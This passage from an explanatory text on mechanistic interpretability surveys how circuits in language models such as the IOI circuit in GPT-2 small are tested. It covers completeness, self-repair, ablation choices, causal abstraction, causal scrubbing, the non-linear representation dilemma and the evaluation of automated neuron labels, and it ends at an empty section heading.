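The circuit {P, Q} has no gap for any subset, so it is complete. It is also minimal. Removing P alone changes nothing, but removing P after Q lowers the score from 3 to 0. This is why the definition of minimality allows the researcher to remove other parts first.

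A circuit can be complete in this sense and still lack parts, because their effects on the single score being measured can cancel. Suppose the model has two more heads, one that always raises the score by 2 and one that always lowers it by 2. The circuit {P, Q} leaves both out, but its score still matches the model's whichever of the circuit's own heads the researcher removes.

### Backup heads and self-repair

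Redundancy in GPT-2 small is less symmetrical than in the example. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads changed what they did. They classed the eight heads that then had the largest effects as backup name movers, leaving out heads already in another class. They acknowledge that the cut-off was arbitrary. Four of the eight closely resemble name movers even before the removal, but one mostly attends to the subject and copies the wrong name.

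Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. Wang and colleagues suspected that it came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

The negative name movers turned out to be involved as well. Wang and colleagues had only been able to guess at why a model would contain heads that work against the right answer, and suggested that they might limit the cost of confident mistakes. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one of them, head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7), on ordinary web text instead of IOI sentences. They found that it does one main thing:

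1. Earlier parts of the model predict a word that has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
2. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

To measure how much of the head this explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything it does except copy suppression. They compared the damage with that from replacing its whole output with an average, and used the formula

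effect explained = 1 − D(only copy suppression kept) / D(nothing kept)

where D is the average distance between the altered model's predictions and the original ones. The result was 76.9%. The remainder includes the question of exactly when the head suppresses a word and how strongly, which they leave open.

Copy suppression explains the role of head 10.7 in the IOI circuit. The name movers predict "Mary", which has already appeared in the text, so head 10.7 lowers the logit for "Mary". Copy suppression also explains some of the self-repair. When a researcher removes the name movers, the negative heads have less of a prediction to suppress, so they lower the logit less and it partly recovers. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair after removing the name movers to the two negative heads. They also found copy suppression, though weaker, in models trained without dropout,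 so dropout can't be the only reason for this part of the effect.

The backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it, and more when the name movers are removed. McDougall and colleagues could not identify the signal that controls this. They tested the obvious candidate, the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit of the name, but removing it from the backup heads' input hardly changed most of the heads.

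### Telling redundant heads from heads that work together

Self-repair also distorts the search for a circuit, because the usual methods score components one at a time. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compares the problem to a puzzle about causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle without her throw, so comparing the outcomes with and without her throw shows no effect. The solution is to hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, so that the bottle breaks only if Suzy throws.

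Vaidyanathan and colleagues do the same with heads. They patch some heads and pin some later ones to their original values so that the pinned heads can't compensate. Since nobody knows in advance which heads to pin, they average over many choices. On IOI, ordinary noising gave the name movers an effect of 0.14 and the backups 0.74, which suggests that the backups contribute most of the effect. With pinning, the effects were 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups. Both pairs of figures are valid. The low figure for the name movers predicts what happens if they fail, and the high one is a better guide to what they contribute while they work.

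They also remove the circuit and run the rest of the model. If the model still shows the behaviour, the circuit is missing something. If other behaviours fail too, the circuit may include general-purpose parts, so they subtract the average damage to other tasks from the damage to the behaviour being studied.

Another approach is to classify the connections between components. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, distinguish three ways in which several components can feed into a later one. In an AND gate the later component needs all of them, in an OR gate any one is enough, and in an ADDER gate each contributes a share. Heimersheim and Nanda had already pointed out that noising can miss redundant parts and denoising can miss parts that only work together. Chen and colleagues turn this into a way of sorting connections:

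| Gate | Noising finds | Denoising finds |
|---|---|---|
| AND | All connections | Some or none |
| OR | Some or none | All connections |
| ADDER | All connections | All connections |

A connection that only noising finds belongs to an AND gate, one that only denoising finds belongs to an OR gate, and one that both find belongs to an ADDER gate. This works only if the two searches are about equally strict. If noising returns a much longer list, some ADDER connections will look like AND connections.

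When Chen and colleagues applied this to the IOI task, the OR gates almost always joined heads that Wang and colleagues had put in the same class, while the AND gates mostly joined heads from different classes. This is the expected pattern if backups cause most of the redundancy. On this and two other tasks, circuits from the combined search were about as faithful as circuits of the same size from noising alone, but removing the combined-search circuits damaged the model more, and they varied less between runs. A search that needs only one connection from each OR gate can pick a different one each time, which is one way a single task can end up with several circuits.

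### Statistical tests on published circuits

Wang and colleagues had to decide for themselves whether a gap of 0.46 was small. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced such judgements with three statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit should score higher than the full model on about half of the inputs, between 40% and 60%.
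- **Independence:** after the circuit's removal, the remaining network's score on an input should be statistically unrelated to the full model's score on it.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a connection from a random path that the researchers have added to it.

They applied these tests to six circuits. Two came from tiny transformers whose weights a compiler had generated from a known program, so the right circuit was known. Three others were an induction circuit, the IOI circuit, and a circuit for completing the documentation of Python functions ("docstring"). The last was a circuit for continuing sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year ("greater-than").

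| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits that fail everything are the two from GPT-2 small. The induction and docstring circuits come from much smaller models.

These tests are demanding, and the equivalence test is odd because it fails a circuit that scores slightly below the model on every input but passes one whose large errors fall evenly above and below the model's scores. Passing the equivalence or independence test also means only that the data didn't show a difference, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the tests miss a real one. Still, the IOI circuit is far from arbitrary, since it was more faithful than random circuits that contained 90%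 of the model's connections.

Shi and colleagues could delete about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections, and about 50% of the greater-than circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness. This is compatible with the earlier finding that every head in the IOI circuit matters, because the two tests measure different things. Shi and colleagues test a connection by removing it while the rest of the circuit stays in place. P and Q in the example would both count as unnecessary on this test, although a circuit needs both to be complete. A circuit that properly includes its backups is therefore likely to fail the test, and some of the connections deleted from the IOI circuit may be backups that Wang and colleagues were right to include.

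### The score depends on the ablation

All of these results depend on what replaces the removed parts. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven published studies and found that no two had removed parts in exactly the same way. They repeated the faithfulness test on the IOI circuit with small changes to the method. Using activity from a single three-name sentence instead of an average lowered the score. So did removing heads at every position in the text instead of only at the positions where the circuit didn't include them. Removing connections instead of whole heads raised it. Miller and colleagues consider the version with connections and specific positions the closest match to what Wang and colleagues claimed. It gave a typical score well over 100%, which means the circuit on its own favours the right name more strongly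 than the whole model does.

The score also depends on whether researchers average before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2 / 2.5, or 80%. Calculating the percentage for each sentence first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages also gave substantially higher scores for the IOI circuit.

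Some of these differences are minor technical details, but the choice of replacement can change what is being tested. Replacing a head's output with its average over three-name sentences removes the information about which name to give, but keeps the information that a name should come next, because a name comes next in every sentence averaged. Replacing it with zeros removes both. A circuit that passes with averages may therefore lack the parts that determine that the next word is a name. Those parts count as missing only if the target behaviour includes predicting that a name comes next, and researchers can't determine that from a set of sentences. Miller and colleagues demonstrate the effect of the replacement with a compiled model in which one connection carries only the positions of the tokens. The positions are the same for every input, so the connection is necessary if the researcher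 replaces activity with zeros and unnecessary if the replacement comes from another input.

### Inputs on which the circuit fails

An average can also hide failures on particular inputs. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's faithfulness varied widely, with the circuit matching the model on average but often not on individual sentences. To find the worst cases, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, paired each of 1,000 IOI sentences with each of 1,000 replacement sentences and measured how far the circuit's predictions were from the model's on all one million pairs.

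One of the worst sentences was "Then, Erica and Justin went to the house. Justin gave a kiss to". The model's top prediction was "Erica", but the circuit's was "them" with several of the replacement sentences. Six of the ten worst pairs involved a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that some parts of the model outside the circuit become active only when the sentence mentions something romantic. This explanation sketch is useful because other researchers can use it to choose sentences when looking for the missing parts.

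But four of those six pairs use the same sentence about Erica, and the other four of the ten involve a basketball. In all ten, the right answer is a woman's name and the replacement sentence has only men's names, so the missing parts might carry information about gender instead. The test was also harder than the original one, because these pairs could differ in the place and the object, while Wang and colleagues had changed only the names. The greater-than circuit did much better on the same kind of test, and its top prediction agreed with the model's even in its ten worst cases.

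Sampling can show that bad cases are rare but not that there are none. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use software that proves facts about neural networks to cover every input in a continuous region Z. For a chosen tolerance δ, the circuit has to satisfy

‖f_C(z) − f_M(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z

where f_C and f_M are the outputs of the circuit and the model. A second guarantee covers the replacement values. It requires the circuit to stay within δ for all the activity that the removed parts could produce on inputs from a region, which deals with some of the arbitrariness that Miller and colleagues found. To prove the first guarantee, Hadad and colleagues join a copy of the circuit to the model, feed both the same input and have the software bound the difference between their outputs.

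They also separate several meanings of "minimal". For example, suppose a model combines its parts with XOR, which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and three of the parts compute x₂, x₁ and x₁ again. Together they give x₂, because the two copies of x₁ cancel. Removing any one of the three changes the answer, so the circuit looks minimal if you test one part at a time. But removing both copies of x₁ leaves a correct circuit.

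So far these guarantees exist for fairly small image models. They cover a region of slightly altered inputs, which makes less sense for sentences than for images because changing a word, such as "drink" to "kiss", is a jump. The guarantees also concern faithfulness, not completeness. A proof could certify the circuit {P} from the earlier example, and a search for the smallest certified circuit would exclude Q by design.

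### Does one dataset mean one mechanism?

Each of these tests starts from a set of inputs that a researcher has assembled and labelled as one task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, point out that this relies on an assumption, usually unstated, that the model handles all of the inputs in the same way. They tested what happens when the assumption is false by mixing addition in equal parts with "entity binding", a task in which the model has to recall, for example, which object is in box D. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, the addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding, where 1 matches the full model and 0 is no better than an empty circuit. The entity-binding circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. But when given the mixture, the standard method returned a single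 circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding.

Nearly all of the connections in the mixed circuit came from one or both of the separate circuits. It wasn't missing any important parts for either task, so a check for missing parts would not have helped. But nothing in it indicated that different inputs use different parts, so a researcher who interpreted it as one mechanism would be describing something the model doesn't have.

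Even within a single task, a circuit found on one set of inputs may not work on another. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, such as IOI sentences with three people instead of two, and checked whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. Circuits worked in both directions for only 43 of 136 pairs of variants, and for only 3 of the 21 IOI pairs. For 86 pairs they worked in one direction, which may mean that one circuit contains the other, and for 7 they worked in neither. A circuit could therefore be complete for the 15 templates that Wang and colleagues used and still lack parts that the model needs for a slightly different sentence.

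Rai and colleagues propose grouping inputs before looking for circuits. They estimate how much each connection contributes to the output on each input, group inputs with similar contribution patterns, and find a separate circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses and test them by checking whether each circuit is less faithful on other groups' inputs than on its own group's.

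## How is the account of what each part does tested?

Wang and colleagues gave each class of heads in the IOI circuit a role. The duplicate-token heads, for example, record where the subject's name first appeared. Path patching provided some evidence for these roles, but their three criteria (faithfulness, completeness and minimality) only concern which heads belong to the circuit. Shuffling the roles among the seven classes would not change any of the three scores.

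Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, say that an algorithmic explanation describes how information flows through a network and which operations change it. Finding information in a network doesn't show that the network uses it. If you throw block letters into a pond, someone with the right apparatus might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use the word. A claim about a component's role therefore has to cover both what its activity stands for and what later components do with it. From both, we can predict what the output would be if the activity stood for something else.

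### Causal abstraction

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) build a general theory around predictions of this kind. The hard part, in their view, is distinguishing a simple algorithm that faithfully simplifies what the network does from a "just-so" story unrelated to the network's internal workings.

In their theory, a researcher has to supply three things:

1. **An algorithm.** This is a set of variables with a rule for calculating each one. For adding three numbers a, b and c, the algorithm might first calculate S = a + b and then output S + c.
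2. **An alignment.** The researcher assigns each variable its own group of neurons, along with a map that converts their activity into a value of the variable. Neurons that match no variable go into a leftover group.
3. **Matching interventions.** For each change i to the neurons, there is a corresponding change ω(i) to the algorithm's variables.

The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every such change,

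τ(network after change i) = algorithm after change ω(i)

where τ applies the maps to translate the network's whole state into values of the variables. It should make no difference whether the researcher changes the network and then translates the result, or translates the change and then runs the algorithm.

The usual change is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching. The researcher copies the activity of one group of neurons from a run on a source input into a run on a base input. The algorithm determines what the new output has to be, whereas in ordinary patching the researcher looks for any change in the relevant output.

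Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and a researcher thinks that a certain group of neurons carries the sum S = a + b. The network outputs 6 for the base input (1, 2, 3) and 15 for the source input (4, 5, 6). The researcher runs the network on the base input but replaces the activations of these neurons with their activations from the source input. S should then be 4 + 5 = 9, and c is still 3, so the output should be 12. The network doesn't output 12 for either input without the patch, so this result would support the researcher's hypothesis.

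But it wouldn't show that the neurons carry a + b. Each number in the source is 3 higher than in the base, so patching any two of them gives 12. A source of (4, 6, 9) is much more informative:

| What the neurons carry | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 6 | 6 |
| a | 9 | 9 |
| b | 9 | 10 |
| c | 9 | 12 |
| a + b | 12 | 13 |
| a + c | 12 | 15 |
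| b + c | 12 | 16 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 19 |

Even the second source doesn't rule out the possibility that the neurons carry a and b separately and a later layer adds them. Patching would then copy both numbers, and the output would be 13 again. No choice of inputs can distinguish this possibility from the original hypothesis, because both imply the same output every time.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

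Researchers repeat the test on many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

IIA = pairs where the patched network's output matches the algorithm's / pairs tested

If the base and source are always the same input, the patch changes nothing, and IIA only measures how often the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

Geiger and colleagues demonstrate a perfect score on a small network whose weights they chose by hand. Its input is two pairs of shapes, and it has to output True if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm checks the first pair, checks the second pair and then compares the two results. For example, the base input (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square) and the source input (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle) each have exactly one matching pair, so the right answer to both is False. If the researcher copies the algorithm's result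 for the second pair from the source into the base, the algorithm now has two matching pairs and outputs True. The network also outputs True when the researcher copies the values of the corresponding neurons. With three shapes there are only 81 possible inputs, so Geiger and colleagues could check every combination of base and source.

Nobody can test every pair of inputs for a language model. *PLOT* (2026) notes that a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) supports the proposed correspondence on the pairs tested but doesn't establish that the algorithm is an abstraction of the network. A hypothesis can also be right for some inputs and wrong for others. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) examines the hypothesis that a model recalls which things in a prompt belong together by using the position of the group it has to find. Among 512 prompts that the model had answered correctly, this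 held perfectly only within certain sets, mainly prompts that asked about a group near the start or end. For such a model, an IIA of 70% would mean that the researcher needs a second hypothesis for prompts that ask about a group in the middle, not that the first is 70% true.

### Distributed alignment search

At first, researchers had to guess which neurons matched which variable. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* calls this a clear limitation, since someone who tests the wrong neurons may miss a structure that exists. Matching variables to groups of neurons also works poorly in networks that spread one piece of information across many neurons.

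Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and others developed, replaces the guess with training:

1. The researcher picks a layer and decides how many dimensions, k, the variable should take up.
2. An orthogonal matrix W, which works like a rotation, converts the layer's activity h into new coordinates Wh. This loses no information.
3. The researcher replaces the first k coordinates of the base run with those of the source run, converts the result back with the inverse of W, and lets the network finish.
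4. Training adjusts W until the output matches the algorithm's as often as possible.
5. The researcher measures IIA on pairs that played no part in the training.

The network's weights stay fixed during the search. According to *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026), the search made interchange interventions practical for large language models. It also makes a high score weaker evidence for the account, and a failure stronger evidence against it, than if a researcher had named the neurons in advance. The search tries a vast number of directions and keeps the ones that work best, so the network is less likely to fail.

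### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention changes a variable and checks for the predicted change in the output. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues published in 2022, does the reverse. It makes every change that should have no effect if the explanation is correct, and checks that the behaviour persists.

The researcher draws one graph of the network's computations and another of the proposed explanation, then says which nodes correspond. In the addition example, the neurons for S should behave the same way for any two inputs with the same a + b. On the input (1, 2, 3), the researcher can therefore replace their activity with that from (2, 1, 50), and the answer should still be 6. Parts of the network that don't appear in the explanation should not affect the answer, so the researcher can replace their activity with that from any random input.

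The algorithm works backwards from the output and makes all of these replacements at once. Each replacement comes from a randomly chosen input that the explanation allows. A single run can therefore combine activity from dozens of inputs, and this mixture will usually disrupt any important connection that the explanation has left out.

Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of brackets is balanced. They scored the result as

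performance recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_model)

L is the loss, which measures how bad the predictions are. L_model is the loss of the normal model, L_scrubbed is the loss after the replacements, and L_shuffled is the loss when the right answers are shuffled.

The first claim was that three heads pass the important information to the output. Two of them check that the sequence starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The third checks that no bracket closes before it has opened. Two further claims described where these heads get their information. The first claim recovered 88% of the performance when combined with the claim about the first two heads' inputs, and 84% when combined with the claim about the third head's inputs. All three claims together recovered 72%.

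The researchers also tested the standard account of induction heads, in which the first layer matters only for the keys. On web text where repeating an earlier sequence often helps, this account recovered only 35% of a two-layer model's performance. They then revised the account to let the head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, to let the query and the copied information depend on more of the first layer's output, and to treat separately three first-layer heads that attend to repeats of the current token. The revised account recovered 86%.

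The rise from 35% to 86% is probably progress, but part of it comes from how the method works. Each revision lets the behaviour depend on more of the model's activity, so it no longer allows some of the replacements that caused damage before. An explanation that treated everything as important would allow no replacements and score 100%. This is why the bracket account did worse as it became more detailed. A score can only be interpreted alongside a statement of how much the explanation rules out, which is Dray's point about overgeneral laws.

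The team became more doubtful about the method. A comment from a few months after publication expresses confusion about how to interpret the scores. In a later comment, Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, said the main contribution was negative results, which had led the team to give up interpretability research. He doubted that anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy. That judgment is harsh, since there is no agreed passing score, but the 35% is hard to dismiss. The textbook induction circuit is among the best-supported findings in the field, yet it left out most of what these heads did for the model on ordinary text.

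Causal scrubbing can also give a high score to a wrong or incomplete explanation, and Redwood Research list several ways:

- **Correlated features.** If two properties always occur together in the data, the method can't tell which of them a component detects.
- **Opposing parts.** Some parts of a model hold back a rule of thumb that doesn't always apply, as the negative name movers may do. If an explanation leaves them out, replacing their activity can make the rest of the circuit look better than it is, which hides other gaps.
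- **Errors that cancel.** Suppose two components each add noise of +1 or −1, always with the same sign. The total is +2 or −2. If the researcher replaces them independently, their noise cancels half of the time, which can improve the predictions and raise the score of an explanation that wrongly treats them as unrelated.

Errors on different inputs can also cancel out when researchers average the loss. A researcher's notes on the method, *interpretability science*, also raise this weakness of single-number scores. As a remedy, Redwood suggests letting an opponent make the explanation more specific in whatever way changes the score most. If an added detail changes the score a lot, the original explanation left out something important.

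### Checking every step

Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing both test an explanation by the final output. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) criticises interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for this, because the score uses only the proposed algorithm's output, not its variables or the connections between them. An explanation could therefore get the output right but the intermediate steps wrong.

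Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, borrow a solution from the analysis of computer programs. They divide the network and the explanation into the same number of steps. At each step, a function α decodes the network's activity into the terms of the explanation, and a function γ converts those terms back into activity. An explanation then has to satisfy four axioms:

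| | Testing one step | Testing all steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| **Compare the decoded activity** | Component equivalence | Prefix equivalence |
| **Compare the final output** | Component replaceability | Prefix replaceability |

Suppose the explanation of the adding network has two steps, "add a and b" and "add c". To test component equivalence for the second step, the researcher decodes S and c from the network's activity, adds them, and compares the sum with the network's answer. To test prefix equivalence, the researcher calculates everything using only the original input and makes the same comparison. To test the replaceability axioms, the researcher also puts the explanation's result back into the network with γ, runs the remaining layers, and checks that the output is the same.

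Each axiom only has to hold with a probability of at least 1 − ε on inputs from a chosen distribution, and a researcher can estimate ε from a test set using standard statistical methods.

The steps of an explanation need to be tested together as well as separately, because small errors can accumulate. If an explanation has ten steps and each is wrong on a different 5% of inputs, the whole chain could be wrong on half of all inputs. Testing each step alone misses this because every test starts from the network's real activity, so errors from earlier steps don't carry over. Palumbo and colleagues point out that a well-known study of a network that does modular addition tested the steps of its explanation separately but not together.

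Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to that network and to a small transformer they had trained on a logic problem. The transformer takes a formula such as "(x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂)" and outputs whether any choice of true and false values makes the formula true. The formulas had ten clauses and at most five variables, so each had at most 32 combinations of values. They concluded that the model first sorts the formula into clauses and then effectively tries out the combinations, and they present evidence that this account satisfies all four axioms.

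The axioms catch mistakes that testing only the output would miss, but they don't limit how complicated α and γ can be. A powerful enough decoder could recover the original input from the network's activity and carry out the explanation's steps itself, so the explanation would pass at every step regardless of what the network was doing.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

Causal abstraction has the same problem, which is the most serious objection to the whole approach. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that almost any algorithm fits almost any network if the map from activity to variables can be arbitrarily complicated.

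The adding network shows why. If no two inputs produce exactly the same activity in a given layer, the activity identifies the input, even if the network has not added anything yet. A complicated map can work out the input from the activity, calculate a + b, and put the result in a coordinate labelled S. When a researcher patches S, the inverse of the map can convert the new value into whatever activity makes the later layers output S + c. The network then passes the test even though the map did the addition. With a different map, the same network would also pass a test of whether it adds b and c first.

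The theorem has five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activity, in every layer.
3. In every layer, there is some activity that would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to place the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

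If these conditions hold, any algorithm that solves the same task counts as an abstraction of the network, at least for interventions that copy activity from other inputs, which are the ones researchers use. The conditions are not very strict. Sutter and colleagues prove that, if we ignore rounding, a transformer with random weights almost certainly meets the second. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce every output in practice.

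The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could find it from a limited amount of data. To test whether they could find one, Sutter and colleagues repeated distributed alignment search with three kinds of map: one that uses the neurons as they are, a linear one, and a non-linear one that is itself a small neural network.

They first gave a three-layer network a version of the task with two pairs of shapes. With linear maps, IIA dropped sharply in the third layer for the algorithm that compares each pair separately. A researcher would normally take this as evidence of where the network keeps the two comparisons. With the non-linear map, the drop disappeared and IIA was close to perfect in every layer. The most complicated map reached more than 80% even when the network's weights were random. But for an algorithm that copies the first item and then works out the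 answer in one step, IIA stayed around 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attributed this to the non-linear map being too small.

The second task was IOI. The proposed algorithm had a single variable, which recorded whether the names appear in the order "A and B … A gave to" or "A and B … B gave to". Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million weights. Only the two larger models learned the task, but with a non-linear map, the algorithm perfectly fitted untrained models of every size. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because an untrained model fails the fifth condition. Only the map had been trained, so the ability to pick the right name must have come from it.

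Researchers who allow only simple maps may reject a correct account because the network stores a variable in a complicated way. But with complicated maps, they may accept an account of something the network doesn't do.

### Which maps to allow

Philosophers have faced a similar problem in deciding when a physical system carries out a computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) recounts an early proposal that a system does so if some mapping matches its states to the computation's states. Many philosophers became convinced by a series of "triviality arguments" that this condition was far too easy to satisfy.

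They give an example in which the mapping is very simple. A circuit decides whether two pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. It calculates two intermediate values: whether the first pair matches, and the final answer, which it gets from all four inputs in one step. The mapping replaces the second value with a new one that is true when the two original values agree, which happens exactly when the second pair matches. After this relabelling, which loses no information, the unchanged circuit appears to follow a different algorithm, in which it checks each pair and then compares the results.

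The usual reply is that researchers should restrict the maps for reasons other than the score. Most restrict them to linear functions, and *Programmable Semantic Interventions* cites Sutter and colleagues' result in support of this choice. The design of transformers also supports it. Attention heads and MLP layers begin with a matrix multiplication, which is linear, so later components can directly use a variable that is stored linearly. If extracting a variable takes an eight-layer network, the rest of the model may have no way to use it.

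Some of the Pythia results support this reply. In the largest model, the non-linear map scored almost perfectly throughout training, even before the model could do the task. The linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's performance, as you would expect if the map was detecting something the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may have learned part of the task too. Sutter and colleagues also cite evidence that some recurrent networks, an older design, store sequences in a non-linear way. They recommend linear maps only to researchers who have reason to believe the features are linear, and otherwise advise weighing the map's accuracy against its complexity.

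*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) suggests three other restrictions: giving each variable its own separate part of the system, penalising maps that ignore real causal influences, and changing several variables at once. It says these make contrived maps harder, but not impossible, to construct.

A map should also work on new inputs, and the hypothesis determines which ones to try. The variable in the IOI algorithm concerns the order of the names, regardless of which names they are, so a map that has found this variable should work equally well on names that were not in its training data. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, IIA was low. Their maps had worked on new sentences with names from training, so an ordinary test set did not reveal the problem.

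Linear maps don't entirely remove the difficulty, even apart from a continuing dispute over whether patching a learned direction can mislead. Suppose a layer of the adding network stores a and b along two perpendicular directions. The direction halfway between them carries a + b, because addition is linear. Patching that direction alone gives exactly the output that the a + b hypothesis predicts, even though the layer only stores the two numbers and the network adds them later. To test whether the addition has already happened, a researcher could check whether a − b can still be recovered from the layer. If it can't, the layer no longer holds the two numbers separately.

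## When does a description of a feature make testable predictions?

In the tests so far, a researcher begins with a variable, such as a sum, and looks for it in the network. In research on features, the researcher often finds a pattern of activity first and then works out what it stands for. The result is usually a short phrase such as "days of the week", called a label or a description. A label is a very incomplete explanation, and many labels are also hard to test because nobody has decided what they rule out.

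### How a feature gets its label

Some researchers label individual neurons, and others label the features learned by a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to express a model's activity as a sum of a few features from a long learned list. Neither the neurons nor the features have names to begin with.

To name a feature, researchers run the model on a large collection of text, pick out the passages that activate the feature most, and ask a person or a language model what these have in common. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) automated this for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. According to *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), GPT-4 saw the 20 passages out of 50,000 that activated a neuron most and wrote a short label.

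The strongest activations are a small and unusual sample. Suppose a researcher runs a model on 1,000 passages and labels a feature "French cities" after reading the top ten:

| Example | Passages | Feature | Does the label apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a cheap flight to Lyon" | 10 | Strongly active | Yes |
| "a cheap flight to Oslo" | 30 | Weakly active | No |
| "the mayor of Lyon resigned" | 40 | Inactive | Yes |
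| "the soup was cold" | 920 | Inactive | No |

The label fits every passage the researcher read, but it misses the 30 passages that activate the feature weakly and wrongly covers 40 that don't activate it. "Air travel" would be a better label, though it wouldn't explain why flights to France activate the feature most strongly.

### Three kinds of prediction

OpenAI, where Bills and colleagues did this work, gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might signal that the next word should start with a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences. The label "full stops" is correct either way, because it only concerns the neuron's inputs. A fuller description could make predictions about three things:

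| Prediction about | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The neuron is active on full stops but not on commas | Predict its activity on unseen text |
| Output | Strengthening it makes capitalised words more likely | Strengthen it and measure the logits |
| Role in a circuit | A later component uses it to count sentences | Change its activity for that component alone and see whether the count changes |

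Most published labels concern only inputs, according to Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*.

### Predicting activity on unseen text

Bills and colleagues tested their labels by simulation. GPT-4 read a label and a new passage and predicted the neuron's activity at each token. The score was the correlation between the predicted activity â and the real activity a:

r = cov(a, â) / (σ_a σ_â)

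Here cov is the covariance and σ is a standard deviation. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real activity. The vast majority of labels scored poorly, but more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8.

Even those scores are less impressive than they look, because each came from only ten passages, five that strongly activated the neuron and five random ones. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) point this out in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is labeled "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the label covers is wrong, but random passages rarely contain "2001". If one passage in 10,000 does, the chance that any of the five random passages contains it is about 0.05%, so the label will almost certainly get a perfect score.

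Huang and colleagues measured two kinds of error separately:

precision = inputs the label covers that activate the neuron / inputs the label covers

recall = inputs the label covers that activate the neuron / inputs that activate the neuron

The "French cities" label has a precision of 10/50, or 20%, and a recall of 10/40, or 25%. Someone who checked only the top ten passages would find a recall of 100% and could not measure precision.

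They applied this to 300 of the labels that had scored at least 0.8. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list words that each label covered and put them into sentences. To measure recall, they searched a large collection of text for sentences that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the label covered them. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was inactive on a sentence about Thursday but active on one about Philadelphia. The labels still contained information, since labels paired with random neurons scored zero on a combined measure of precision and recall, while the correct pairs scored 0.56.

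Some labels were too vague to test without first deciding what they covered. More than 30% of the labels in the whole collection contained the words "related to". The label "mentions of pizza and related food items" doesn't specify whether the neuron should be active on "tomato". A researcher who decides this after seeing the activity can make the label fit any result, as with Dray's overgeneral law. Huang and colleagues suggested replacing English with a formal language, and *Semantic Regexes* (2025) describes features in a structured language of this kind.

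### The interpretability illusion

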